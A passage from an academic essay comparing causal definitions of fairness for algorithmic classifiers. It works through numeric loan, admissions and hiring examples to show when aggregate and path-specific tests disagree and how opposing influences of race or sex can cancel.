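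A lender could get a different verdict under this approach than under Chockler and Halpern's. For example, a woman who would repay a loan might be refused one because her salary is too low, and her salary might be low because employers underpay women. If repayment is the true outcome, she has a complaint under this approach, because her sex affects the decision through her salary by a path that does not include repayment. A regulator who had allowed salary under Chockler and Halpern's approach would dismiss her complaint. Di Bello and colleagues leave open whether their argument extends beyond trials.

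Fixing the true outcome does not remove all discretion either, because someone still has to draw the causal graph. To defend evidence that matches a defendant to a crime, Di Bello and colleagues draw an arrow from shoe size to the crime, arguing that having size 10 feet makes someone more likely to commit a crime that leaves size 10 prints. They make the same argument about a witness who reports having seen a Black man at the scene. Their verdicts are sensible, but they depend on describing the crime by details that investigators discovered afterwards. If the crime were described simply as a burglary, it would not depend on shoe size, and the influence of sex through shoe size would not pass through the crime.

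### What changes when race or sex changes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper problem with the switch itself. Causal models assume modularity, which means that one can intervene on one part of the model without altering the others. In the usual diagram of the Berkeley admissions case, sex affects the choice of department, and both affect admission. To measure the direct effect of sex, one changes sex and keeps the department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that sex and choice of department are not separate things. They argue that men's greater tendency to study mathematics is part of what sex is as a social category, so it is a mistake to model it as an effect of sex.

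Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this with a diagram that has arrows between being Catholic and attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting papal infallibility. If the diagram were modular, one could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday Shabbat service for all Catholics, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. They think this makes no sense because such practices constitute Catholicism, much as hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule. They accept that a particular Catholic can skip Mass or reject the Pope, but claim that the meaning of the category would change if the practices did.

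Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue against defining sex as a bodily trait and studying its effects. They give the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because her childhood bully had them. That may be irrational or unkind, but it lacks the special wrongness of sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. They would acquire one if society steered people who had them away from mathematics and towards the humanities. So the patterns that a causal model separates off as indirect effects are what make the direct effect discriminatory. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) applies the same idea to audit studies, where researchers compare employers' responses to applicants named Greg and Jamal rather than Katie and Claire. Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) had already rejected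 the practice of detecting discrimination by measuring a "treatment effect of race".

For the aggregate criterion, the objection matters mainly for the allowed variables. Other features are free to change with the attribute, so it matters little whether they are effects of sex or parts of it. But if the choice of department is an allowed variable and also part of what sex is, a tester who switches a person's sex while keeping the department fixed has switched only part of that person's sex. The objection is a bigger problem for path-by-path criteria, because measuring the influence along one path requires separating sex from the features on the other paths as well.

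Another difficulty affects both kinds of criterion even if race and sex do have separable effects. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) describes Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school, and the search for his white counterpart, Greg.

| Candidate for Greg | School | Grade average |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to Jamal except for race | Jamal's school | 3.7 |
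| Adjusted for the racial gap at Jamal's school | Jamal's school | 3.9 |
| Adjusted for the national racial gap | A mostly white school nearby | 3.82 |

The essay is aimed at path-specific methods, but a tester using the aggregate criterion needs the same information. If school and grades are both allowed variables, Greg is the student in the first row. If neither is, the tester has to say which school he would have attended and what grades he would have earned there. A correct structural equation for grades would determine those grades from Jamal's own background factors rather than from an average gap, but Kusner and colleagues conceded that data cannot show which equation is correct. Phenomenal World concludes that people first decide which outcomes are unjust and then draw their causal diagrams to match. That seems too sweeping, since a diagram can also reveal an influence nobody had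 suspected, but it fairly describes how people choose which paths to exempt.

### Race and sex as higher-level variables

One common response is to study perceived race instead of race, since an employer reacts only to what a job application suggests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine this approach in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Milan Mossé, Kara Schechtman, Frederick Eberhardt and Thomas Icard say they think it only moves the problem, because perceiving someone's race is bound up with perceiving their name and education. Di Bello and colleagues briefly sketch an alternative. They would remove the race variable from the graph and represent race by the strength of the connections among the other variables, so that switching race means changing those strengths.

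Mossé and colleagues grant that race and gender are social constructions but argue that causal models can still represent them. They think the mistake is putting gender and its constituents in the same model. They compare gender to colour. Suppose a trainer has taught a bird to peck at anything red. In one model, the bird pecks because an object is crimson, and in a simpler one, it pecks because the object is red. The object's being red is the same fact as its being crimson, described more coarsely, and not a further cause. Nobody could turn a red object blue while leaving it crimson.

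A function τ, called an alignment, translates the detailed model into the simpler one by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention I on the detailed model,

τ(P_low after I) = P_high after τ(I)

Here P_low and P_high are the probability distributions in the detailed and simple models. The equation means that repainting the object and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the repainting into the simple model (as "red becomes blue") and then applying it there. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency.

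For gender, the detailed model contains features such as names, pronouns, dress and education, and the alignment defines which combinations of them make someone a man or a woman. Switching a person's gender means changing enough of these features that the alignment maps them to a different gender. Gender cannot change unless at least one of these features does, but this no longer violates modularity, because modularity has to hold only within each model. The original version of the paper, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, made the same argument about race.

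The difficulty is that there are many ways to change enough features. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the name Anne with Andrew may affect an employer differently from replacing Barnard, a women's college, with Columbia. This matters a great deal when influences cancel. Suppose, crudely, that an applicant counts as a woman if at least two of three features are typical of women: her name, her dress in a photograph and her sports club. The employer's classifier deducts five points for a woman's name and adds five for a women's sports club:

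R = 60 − 5 × name + 5 × club

An applicant with all three features scores 60. Her certificate, the allowed variable, stays fixed throughout.

| Features changed to make her a man | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | 0 |
| Name and club | 60 | 0 |
| Name and dress | 65 | +5 |
| Dress and club | 55 | −5 |

Under the alignment, every row counts as a switch from woman to man, but the effects differ. Causal consistency therefore fails, and gender has no single net unmediated effect. The classifier passes the fairness test if name and club change together and fails it otherwise.

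Mossé and colleagues allow the condition to hold approximately, but five points in either direction would exceed any useful tolerance. They also require the comparison to be normatively relevant, meaning that it involves the kinds of men and women who ought to be treated similarly, and they leave others to decide which kinds those are. A tester who was unsure could try all four switches and require that none of them produce a change. The classifier would then fail, because the last two rows separate the effect of the name from the effect of the club, much as a path-by-path test would.

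## Path-by-path criteria and where they disagree with the aggregate one

A path-by-path test has to switch the protected attribute along one path to the decision but not along the others. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, defines the effect along a path as, roughly, how much a change in the cause would alter the outcome if only that path transmitted the change. He discusses a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy. The effect through the chemical is how much a woman's risk would change if she had the chemical in her blood but were still as likely to become pregnant as without the pill.

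### Switching the attribute along one path

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* goes through the calculation for a college. Race (A) affects an applicant's educational opportunities (E). Opportunities affect preparation for college (M) and the score on an admissions test (T), and preparation affects the test score too. The admissions committee sees only race and the test score. It might accept the influence of race through preparation but object to the path A → E → T → R, which could reflect access to coaching. The paper leaves the equations general, but simple ones, without background factors, make the steps visible:

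E = 10 − 2A

M = 3E

T = M + 2E

R = T + 4A

Here A is 1 for a minority applicant, and the last equation gives minority applicants four extra points. To find the effect along one path, we work through the variables in causal order, computing each one on the path from the switched value of the variable before it and the old values of its other causes.

| | Majority applicant | Race switched on every path | Race switched only on A → E → T → R |
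|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities (E) | 10 | 8 | 8 for the test, 10 for preparation |
| Preparation (M) | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Test score (T) | 50 | 40 | 30 + 2 × 8 = 46 |
| Final score (R) | 50 | 44 | 46 |

The path-specific effect is 46 − 50 = −4. The same procedure gives −6 for the path through preparation and +4 for the direct arrow, and the three add up to the total effect of −6.

In the last column the applicant's opportunities have two values, which is impossible for a real applicant. The aggregate criterion avoids this by giving every variable a single value. If preparation is the allowed variable, fixing it at 30 and switching race gives E = 8, T = 46 and R = 50. The net unmediated effect is zero because the four extra points offset the four lost on the test.

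Path-specific effects, like natural effects, need a baseline. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* objects that methods for removing path-specific effects use an arbitrary baseline, which can make the resulting classifier less accurate.

### Tests that inspect the arrows

Kilbertus and colleagues say in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) that a classifier exhibits unresolved discrimination if any bypassing path leads to its output. The path through the test and the direct arrow each make the college fail this criterion. The sizes and signs of the influences do not matter, so the college would still fail if it changed the bonus from four points to another number.

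*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), by Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim, also defines a separate criterion for each mechanism, whether direct, indirect or spurious (common-cause). An outcome is "totally fair" only if it meets all three, so a favourable direct influence cannot compensate for an unfavourable indirect one.

A test based on the arrows in a causal graph can fail a classifier whose scores the protected attribute does not affect. Chockler and Halpern define an arrow to mean that some change in the first variable would change the second in some circumstances. Suppose neighbourhoods have three grades, race moves people only between the first and second grades, and the classifier penalises only the third. Race affects the grade and the grade affects the score, so both arrows belong in the graph, but switching race changes nobody's score. One could defend the stricter verdict as a precaution,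 since the classifier would disadvantage a racial group if race began to move people into the third grade.

The path-by-path verdict also depends on how much detail the graph contains. In the earlier loan model, the bank subtracts twice the neighbourhood default rate N and adds three times the programme record P. These can be combined into one variable, Q = −2N + 3P. The influences of race on N and P cancel within Q, so a graph with Q in place of N and P has no arrow from A to Q. The bank passes on this graph and fails on the detailed one, although it makes the same decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues could reply that the detailed graph shows a real burden, because minority applicants do lose six points for their neighbourhoods. But the default rate may itself be the sum of opposing influences of race, and so may each of its components. Someone who wants to condemn every path therefore has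 to say how detailed the graph should be.

### Tests that add up the forbidden paths

Other researchers measure an effect instead of looking for arrows. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had their attribute been different along the unfair pathways. They describe an earlier method, from Nabi and Shpitser's *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), that estimates the effect along the unfair paths and keeps it within a small range while fitting the model. Both methods switch the attribute on all the unfair paths at once. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* also defines path-specific fairness for a collection of paths, and shows that it becomes counterfactual fairness when the collection includes every path and the people compared share all their observed features.

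If the unfair set consists of all the bypassing paths, this kind of test is the aggregate criterion. Every path through an allowed variable lies outside the set, so the allowed variables keep the value M(0) that they had before the switch. The attribute changes for everything else. The effect along the set is therefore

R(1, M(0)) − R(0, M(0))

which is the net unmediated effect. For the college, both calculations give zero. So a researcher can define fairness with path-specific effects and still let influences cancel. The disagreement with the aggregate criterion is about which paths to group together before checking for zero.

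Chiappa and Gillam's own linear model allows cancellation in this way. In it the attribute affects the outcome directly and through two features, here called K and L, and K also affects L. Chiappa and Gillam count the direct path and both paths through K as unfair, but treat the path from the attribute straight to L as fair. Their formula for the joint unfair effect is

(direct weight) + (effect of A on K) × [(weight of K) + (effect of K on L) × (weight of L)]

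With illustrative values of 1, 2, 1, −1.5 and 1, in that order, this is 1 + 2 × (1 − 1.5) = 0. The three unfair paths contribute +1, +2 and −3, which cancel, so the decision counts as fair.

In the same model, a set of paths can separate fair from unfair effects as Chiappa and Gillam want, but a list of allowed variables cannot, because L lies on both a fair path and an unfair one. Allowing L would also allow the unfair path from K to L, and leaving L off the list would forbid the fair path.

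Testing a set of paths jointly can also give perverse results when one of the paths is a remedy for bias. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* suggests that a college might want to permit the direct use of race, as part of an affirmative action policy, while guarding against cultural bias in tests. If the college in the example does this, the unfair set contains only the path through the test, whose effect is −4, and the college fails. To pass, it would have to classify its four-point bonus as an unfair influence too, so that the bonus offsets the effect of the test.

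### Separate limits for separate channels

In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Lu Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) divide the forbidden paths into direct and indirect ones and test each group separately. (Lu Zhang is not the Zhang who wrote with Bareinboim.) In their example, race affects a loan decision directly, and also through the applicant's postcode and through income. They treat the direct effect as direct discrimination, the effect through the postcode as indirect discrimination, and the effect through income as explainable. They call variables such as the postcode redlining attributes, after the practice of refusing loans to whole districts.

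For each channel, they compute how much the probability of a favourable decision changes when the protected attribute is switched along that channel alone. They find discrimination if the change exceeds a threshold τ in either direction, so the test protects both groups. The law is supposed to supply τ, and they cite British sex discrimination legislation of 1975 as setting it at 5 percentage points.

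A nonzero threshold can make separate tests more lenient than a joint one. If the direct and indirect channels each disadvantage women by 4 points and the threshold is between 4 and 8 points, neither effect exceeds it. In a linear model the two effects add up to 8 points, so a joint test with the same threshold would detect discrimination.

Zhang and colleagues also forbid some paths that the aggregate criterion permits. They count a path as indirect discrimination if it contains any redlining attribute, even if it later passes through a justified one. For example, suppose postcode is a redlining attribute and living in a poor district lowers a person's income. They would count the path from race through postcode and income to the loan as discrimination, whereas the aggregate criterion permits it if income is an allowed variable.

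Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, test three channels: direct, indirect and spurious. Society or a court decides which of them business necessity justifies. A forbidden channel must carry no effect from the attribute to the prediction. Earlier work on path-specific fairness stopped there, leaving the permitted channels unrestricted. Plečko and Bareinboim add that a permitted channel must carry the same effect to the prediction as it carries to the true outcome:

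effect of A on Ŷ through the channel = effect of A on Y through the channel

Suppose that race lowers the repayment rate by two points through salary. Under the added rule, a bank may let race lower its predicted repayment rate by two points through salary, but not by ten. The aggregate criterion has no such limit. The added rule would expose the bank that hid applicants' gender in the last digit of their salaries, provided the graph showed gender affecting the altered figure. But a bank that reduced race's effect through salary to one point, to narrow the racial gap, would also fail. And if the recorded outcome is a product of prejudice, such as past hiring decisions, the rule requires the classifier to reproduce that prejudice along any permitted path.

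Plečko and Bareinboim apply their procedure to the company Northpointe's predictions of who would reoffend within two years in Broward County, Florida. For illustration, they suppose that a court permits differences due to age and sex but forbids race from having any influence, either directly or through juvenile offences, prior offences or the current charge. The table shows differences in percentage points, and a positive number means a higher rate for non-White people.

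| Channel | Status | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Forbidden | −0.1 | +6.0 |
| Through offences and charge | Forbidden | +5.1 | +7.7 |
| Age and sex | Permitted | +3.2 | +3.8 |

The predictions fail in both forbidden channels. In the permitted channel, the difference between 3.2 and 3.8 is not statistically significant. The forbidden effects have the same sign and, under Plečko and Bareinboim's definitions, add up exactly, for a total of 13.7 points, so the predictions would also fail an aggregate test with no allowed variables.

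Matching the true outcome becomes harder once a score is turned into a decision. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company whose human recruiters hired 49% of women and 51% of men. The most accurate score gives each woman 0.49 and each man 0.51, preserving the two-point gap. If the company then hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires every man and no woman. Even if business necessity justified the original gap, the decision's effect would be fifty times as large. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish weak and strong forms of business necessity and call for regulators to say how they want to treat such amplification.

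### Proxy discrimination

The second criterion of Kilbertus and colleagues starts from the opposite presumption to their first. It accepts the influence of the protected attribute unless that influence passes through a proxy, such as a postcode. A classifier exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy K if, for all values k and k′,

P(R | do(K = k)) = P(R | do(K = k′))

This is also an aggregate test, but the tester changes the proxy instead of the attribute. The change can affect the score along every path from the proxy, and only the sum of these effects has to be zero.

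Suppose K measures the wealth of an applicant's postcode, X is the applicant's savings, and a bank gives K a weight of w:

X = 2K − 3A + V

R = X + wK

Raising K by one adds 2 points to the score through savings and w points directly. The bank passes only if w = −2, so it has to count a wealthy postcode against applicants to cancel the postcode's effect on savings. Chiappa and Gillam find the same constraint in their own linear model and object that it achieves fairness by cancelling the proxy out of the prediction entirely, along with any legitimate information the proxy contains.

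With w = −2, the score reduces to V − 3A. Race still lowers minority applicants' scores by three points through their savings, so the bank fails the aggregate criterion if savings are not an allowed variable. The bank in the loan model has the opposite result. It passes the aggregate criterion but fails the proxy test, because raising the neighbourhood default rate by one lowers an applicant's score by two points. Under the proxy criterion, influences can cancel if they leave the same proxy by different routes, but not if they pass through different proxies.

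### When the verdicts agree

Two earlier cases show how much the grouping matters. The opposing influences run through the neighbourhood default rate and the programme record in the loan model, and through gaps in work history and the direct arrow in the bookkeeping case. The table assumes that the testers tolerate no effect and treat default rates, programme records and work-history gaps as redlining attributes or proxies.

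| Test | Loan model | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate criterion | Pass | Pass |
| Joint effect of all bypassing paths | Pass | Pass |
| Direct and indirect channels separately (Zhang and colleagues) | Pass | Fail |
| Each bypassing path separately | Fail | Fail |
| No unresolved discrimination | Fail | Fail |
| No proxy discrimination | Fail | Fail |

The third row differs between the bank and the employer because the bank's two influences both belong to the indirect channel, while the employer's belong to different channels. This difference is hard to justify morally. An applicant who loses points because of her neighbourhood has much the same complaint as one who loses them because of gaps in her work history, and in both cases something else about her group offsets the loss. Zhang and colleagues have a legal reason for separating the channels, since the law usually distinguishes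 direct from indirect discrimination.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* examines the usual Berkeley diagram, at first assuming that no hidden factor connects the variables. The direct arrow is the only path that bypasses department, so there are no separate paths to group. The paper proves that removing this arrow is equivalent to requiring that, with the department fixed, switching sex would change no applicant's result. K-fairness is weaker because it requires only equal probabilities of admission. The paper also proves that both requirements permit exactly the same distributions of data. No one can therefore tell from admissions records alone whether a college ignores sex or favours men in some cases and women in others, with the effects cancelling out within each department.

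When a linear model has several bypassing paths, the joint test and the separate tests agree if all the effects have the same sign, because such effects sum to zero only if each is zero. Northpointe's forbidden effects all had the same sign. The tests disagree when nonzero effects of opposite sign sum to zero. They can also disagree about the size of the problem. A bank with effects of −6 and +5 fails both kinds of test, but it fails the joint test by one point and one of the separate tests by six.

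### Why path effects need not add up

Outside linear models, the two criteria can disagree even when the path effects have the same sign. In a simpler example, all of a bank's minority applicants live in high-default neighbourhoods (N = 1) and have a record in the counselling programme (P = 1), while all of its majority applicants have N = 0 and P = 0. Neither variable is allowed. The table gives the change in a majority applicant's score when race switches along one path or both, under three scoring rules.

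| Scoring rule | Neighbourhood path only | Programme path only | Both paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 60 − 10N + 10P | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| R = 60 − 10NP | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| R = 60 − 10N − 10P + 20NP | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The separate effects add up to the joint effect only in the first row. The second bank deducts ten points only from applicants who have both features. Switching one path doesn't change the score, because the other feature is still missing. A tester who measured each path separately would therefore pass a bank that deducts ten points from every minority applicant.

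The third bank deducts ten points from anyone who has one feature without the other, perhaps because it regards the mismatch as a sign of fraud. Each path is harmful alone, but the two combined are harmless. A tester who examined them separately would fail the bank for penalising a combination that none of its applicants has. The aggregate criterion seems to give the better result in both cases.

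In the third rule, the neighbourhood lowers the score if the programme record is absent and raises it if the record is present. When variables interact like this, "the same sign" has to mean that every path pushes the score in the same direction, whatever values the variables on the other paths take. Otherwise, a zero sum does not imply that each path has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their direct and indirect effects need not sum to the effect of both channels together. Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, argues against reading path-specific effects as independent contributions to a total. Each is the result of letting a particular change travel along some paths and not others, and switching a person from Black to white is a different change from switching them from white to Black. The second bank illustrates his point. A minority applicant starts at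 50 points, and switching either path alone raises her score to 60, as does switching both. The neighbourhood path therefore has an effect of 10 for minority applicants and 0 for white applicants, and there is no fact about which number is its contribution. Running the separate tests from both starting points would at least reveal a problem with this bank.

We can make the effects add up by measuring each from where the last one stopped, as Plečko and Bareinboim do with their channels. For the second bank, switching the neighbourhood path first changes the majority applicant's score by 0, and then switching the programme path changes it by −10. In the reverse order, the neighbourhood path accounts for the whole −10. The sum is the same either way, but each path's share of it depends on the order of the calculation.

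Weinberger also asks whether discrimination is a property of paths or of path-specific effects, a question he thinks researchers have neglected. If it is a property of paths, the second bank discriminates through the neighbourhood and the programme, since its score depends on both. If it is a property of the effects of single paths, measured from the majority's position, the bank does not discriminate, even though its rule lowers every minority applicant's score by ten points. Anyone who wants to judge effects one path at a time therefore needs to test the joint effect as well.

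## Three ways in which influences cancel

Philosophers argued about opposing influences long before anyone used them to judge a classifier. Their standard example, which Germund Hesslow described in the 1970s, is the contraceptive pill. The pill raises a woman's risk of thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, through a chemical in her blood, but it also lowers that risk by preventing pregnancy.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chemical raises the risk by 2 in 10,000 and a pregnancy raises it by 4 in 10,000. If a woman has an even chance of becoming pregnant without the pill and no chance with it, preventing pregnancy lowers her risk by 0.5 × 4 = 2 in 10,000. This cancels the chemical's effect, so the pill leaves her overall risk unchanged. For a woman who would not become pregnant anyway, the pill adds 2 in 10,000. Pearl points out that the direct effect is a stable biological relationship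 that carries over from one society to another, whereas the total effect varies with things like marital status.

In *A Tale of Two Effects*, Hitchcock (2001) distinguishes the net effect of a cause from its component effects. The net effect of the pill is the overall change in a woman's risk from taking it, including all its consequences. A component effect is its influence along one route. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs to know the net effect for someone in her position, while a chemist trying to make a safer pill needs to know the component effect through the chemical.

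Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, goes further and denies that there is a single causal relation for philosophers to analyse. He observes that the index of Pearl's book *Causality* lists definitions of total effect, direct effect, actual cause and several other notions, but no definition by Pearl of causation itself. If Hitchcock is right, a bank and an applicant can disagree about whether race affected her score and both be correct, because one means the net effect and the other means a component of it. His view does not settle which of these matters for fairness.

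### Opposing paths within one person

In the loan model, every minority applicant loses six points through the default rate in her neighbourhood and gains six through her counselling record. The two effects cancel within her own score, so no other applicant has to lose points to offset her loss. The aggregate criterion permits this kind of cancellation.

Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, give a simpler case. Interviewers add a point to the score of everyone in a favoured group, for whom A = 1. The interview score is X = A + U, where U is the applicant's ability. An employer who hires on X passes the interviewers' bias on. If the employer subtracts A, the result is

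R = X − A = U

and only ability is left. Sex or race still influences R along two paths, by +1 through the interview and −1 through the correction, but switching it changes nobody's result. Dutta and colleagues want any measure of disparity to be zero here. They reason that no proxy for the protected attribute affects the decision any longer.

Their test for this is a quantity called counterfactual causal influence:

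CCI = E |h(A, U) − h(A′, U)|

Here h gives the output for each combination of the attribute and the background factors, and A′ is a second, independent draw of the attribute. If each group makes up half the population, A and A′ differ half the time, so the CCI is 0.5 for the raw interview score and 0 for the corrected one. Opposing paths can cancel inside h, before the subtraction, but the absolute value prevents one person's gain from cancelling another's loss.

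An employer can have a CCI of zero without hiring sensibly. Dutta and colleagues note that someone who hired by tossing a coin would also score zero. The cancellation depends on circumstances staying the same. If the interviewers' bias grew to 1.5 points and the employer still subtracted 1, half a point would remain. The bank in the loan model is more exposed to such changes than the employer because its two paths are unrelated. If the counselling programme closed, minority applicants would lose six points with nothing to offset the loss.

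### Gains and losses that fall on different people

Suppose the counselling programme now has places for only half of the minority applicants and allots them by lottery, but each place improves a person's record by twice as much. The equation for the programme record changes from P = 2A + U3 to

P = 4AB + U3

where B is 1 for lottery winners and 0 for losers, with equal probability. The rest of the model stays the same, with a neighbourhood default rate of N = 3A + U2 and a score of R = S − 2N + 3P. The table follows applicants with a salary of 12 and with U2 and U3 both zero. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 10.

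| Applicant | Default rate | Programme record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 12 | Approve |
| Minority, won the lottery | 3 | 4 | 18 | Approve |
| Minority, lost the lottery | 3 | 0 | 6 | Refuse |

Switching A from 0 to 1 with the salary fixed moves the score from 12 to either 18 or 6. The average change is zero, as in the original model, but the approval rate falls from 100% to 50%. With a cutoff of 15 instead of 10, the same switch would raise it from 0% to 50%. So the average change in score does not determine whether the minority gets more loans or fewer.

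This bank fails K-fairness because the minority's scores are more spread out, but a tester who computed only the controlled direct effect on the score would pass it.

According to Weinberger, philosophers long failed to distinguish cancellation across paths from cancellation across people. Nancy Cartwright defended the idea that the pill affects thrombosis in two ways, but she treated its net effect as an average over different women. Ellery Eells, who called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept", denied that the pill has two effects in any population. Under Weinberger's definition of a path-specific effect, the pill can have both effects in a single woman. The distinction matters for fairness because the average effect across people can be zero even when half of them are made worse off.

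Dutta and colleagues give an extreme example of this. A company shows an advertisement for a software-engineering job to men whose coding skills are above a threshold and to women whose skills are below it. If half of each sex is above the threshold, half the men and half the women see the advertisement. But none of the skilled women see it, although they are among the people it is meant for.

Dutta and colleagues describe such cases using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. Learning whether someone saw the advertisement reveals nothing about their sex, so the visible disparity is 0 bits. Someone who also knows the person's skill can determine their sex with certainty, so the total disparity is 1 bit. Dutta and colleagues call the difference masked disparity.

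If neither sex nor skill is an allowed variable, the advertisement satisfies even K-fairness, because a person of either sex has a 50% chance of seeing it. If coding skill is allowed, the tester holds it fixed and finds the problem, because switching a skilled man to a woman removes the advertisement and switching an unskilled man to a woman makes it appear.

Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, raise the same objection to methods that only bring the average unfair effect to zero. They propose to control the probability of individual unfairness:

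P(Y₀ ≠ Y₁)

Y₀ is a person's decision with the attribute at 0, and Y₁ is the decision after switching the attribute to 1 along the unfair paths only. This probability is 1 for the job advertisement, 0.5 for the applicants in the lottery table, and 0 in the original loan model. So under this measure, opposing paths can cancel within a person, but effects on different people cannot cancel each other.

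Nobody can observe both decisions for the same person, so this probability cannot be measured directly. Chikahara and colleagues therefore penalise an upper limit on it, equal to twice what the probability would be if the two decisions were independent. This limit can be high even for a classifier that ignores sex. If such a classifier approves half of all applicants, its limit is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1, the same as for the discriminatory advertisement. Chikahara and colleagues concede that their condition may be too strict, although in their experiments the classifier was about as accurate as one trained with Chiappa and Gillam's method.

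### An allowed influence offset by a bypassing one

A bypassing path can also cancel an allowed path. Chockler and Halpern introduce this with two versions of a bank where all women have low salaries and all men have high ones. The first version approves small loans for everybody and large loans only for people with high salaries. A woman who asks for a large loan is refused, but would be approved if she were a man. The bank fails if no variable is allowed and passes once salary is allowed, because gender affects the decision only through salary.

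The second version is the earlier bank that approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Allowing salary now has the opposite result.

| A woman's application | Salary | Impulsivity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she is | Low | Low | Approve |
| Gender switched, nothing fixed | High | High | Approve |
| Gender switched, salary fixed | Low | High | Refuse |

When no variables are allowed, the paths through salary and impulsivity both count, and their effects cancel under the aggregate criterion. Once the regulator allows salary, only the path through impulsivity counts, so nothing cancels its effect.

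It is unclear who could complain about this bank. Switching a man's gender while holding his high salary fixed changes nothing. A decision changes only when the tester turns a low-paid woman into a low-paid man, and none of the applicants are low-paid men. The failed test shows that if such a man applied, the bank would refuse him a loan that it gives to women on the same pay. The bank has not shown that impulsivity justifies this.

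Salimi and colleagues describe a college that harms people who actually apply. Both its departments admit applicants based on their hobbies, which differ between men and women. Department A admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, and Department B does the reverse. Yet the college as a whole admits 32% of each sex.

These rates imply that 80% of the men apply to department B and 80% of the women to department A, so most people apply where their own sex does badly. If the college treated the men as women but left them in the departments they had chosen, their admission rate would rise from 32% to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 68%. If they also chose departments as women do, the rate would fall back to 32%. The choice of department, an allowed variable, hides a large influence that passes through hobbies. The aggregate criterion detects this influence because it fixes the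 department before switching sex.

Holding the allowed variable fixed can also penalise a correction. Dutta and colleagues return to the employer's score X = A + U, but now X comes from a coding test that is critical for the job. "Critical" is their word for an allowed variable. The employer again subtracts A and hires on ability alone. Dutta and colleagues argue that this is free of disparity because sex has no total influence on the decision, so there is no influence to exempt.

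The aggregate criterion gives a different verdict. If the tester fixes the coding score at m, the result is m − A, and switching A from 0 to 1 lowers it by a point. So the employer passed while the score was an ordinary variable, but fails once it is permitted to use the score. Failing the employer makes sense if the extra point reflects better coding, since the employer is then marking down the better coders because of their sex, but it makes much less sense if the extra point is an error in the test. In that case, a regulator could avoid this failure by refusing to allow the uncorrected score.

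### Fixing more than the allowed variables

Salimi and colleagues designed justifiable fairness to find influences that a single test could miss. It requires K-fairness for the set of allowed variables and for every larger set that contains it. In the original loan model, salary is the only allowed variable, so there are four sets to test.

| Variables fixed | Score | Effect of switching A from 0 to 1 |
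|---|---|---|
| Salary | s − 2U2 + 3U3 | 0 |
| Salary and default rate | s − 2n + 6a + 3U3 | +6 |
| Salary and programme record | s − 6a − 2U2 + 3p | −6 |
| All three | s − 2n + 3p | 0 |

The bank passes the first test, the one the aggregate criterion uses. Once the tester also fixes the programme record, the six points it contributed can no longer change with race, and the six-point loss through the neighbourhood appears. The bank therefore fails justifiable fairness. Fixing more variables prevents the cancellation without the need to calculate path-specific effects, and every variable has a single value throughout.

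The number of sets doubles with every variable that is not allowed, so 20 such variables give 2^20 sets, or just over a million. Salimi and colleagues avoid most of this work by proving that the classifier is justifiably fair if every directed path from the protected attribute to the outcome contains an allowed variable. The converse also holds if the data are faithful to the causal graph, meaning that every statistical independence in the data follows from the graph's structure.

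The faithfulness assumption rules out exact cancellation. The loan model violates it, because the score is independent of race at each salary even though the graph contains two bypassing paths. *CausalPre* and much other work on preparing fair training data assume faithfulness. The assumption is reasonable when nobody has chosen the strengths of the influences, since they would then cancel only if they happened to match exactly. It is poor for a classifier trained to have a net effect of zero, because training adjusts the weights to make the influences cancel.

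Justifiable fairness can still miss masked disparity, depending on how the data divide up a person's features. If the advertiser records sex and coding skill separately, the tester can fix skill and find that sex matters. Dutta and colleagues consider a case where the two are digits of one code, as parts of a postcode might be. The tester can then only leave the whole code free or fix all of it. The advertiser passes both tests, because men and women have equal chances of seeing the advertisement when the code is free, and nothing is left to vary when it is fixed. Dutta and colleagues describe the test as selecting people with a given code, whereas Salimi and colleagues set the code by intervention, but the result here is the same.

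### When ability cancels instead of sex

Two simpler methods are meant to separate allowed influences from the rest. One compares the outcomes of men and women who have the same values of the allowed variables. The other treats every influence along a path through an allowed variable as exempt. Dutta and colleagues construct a counterexample to each, using the same two features.

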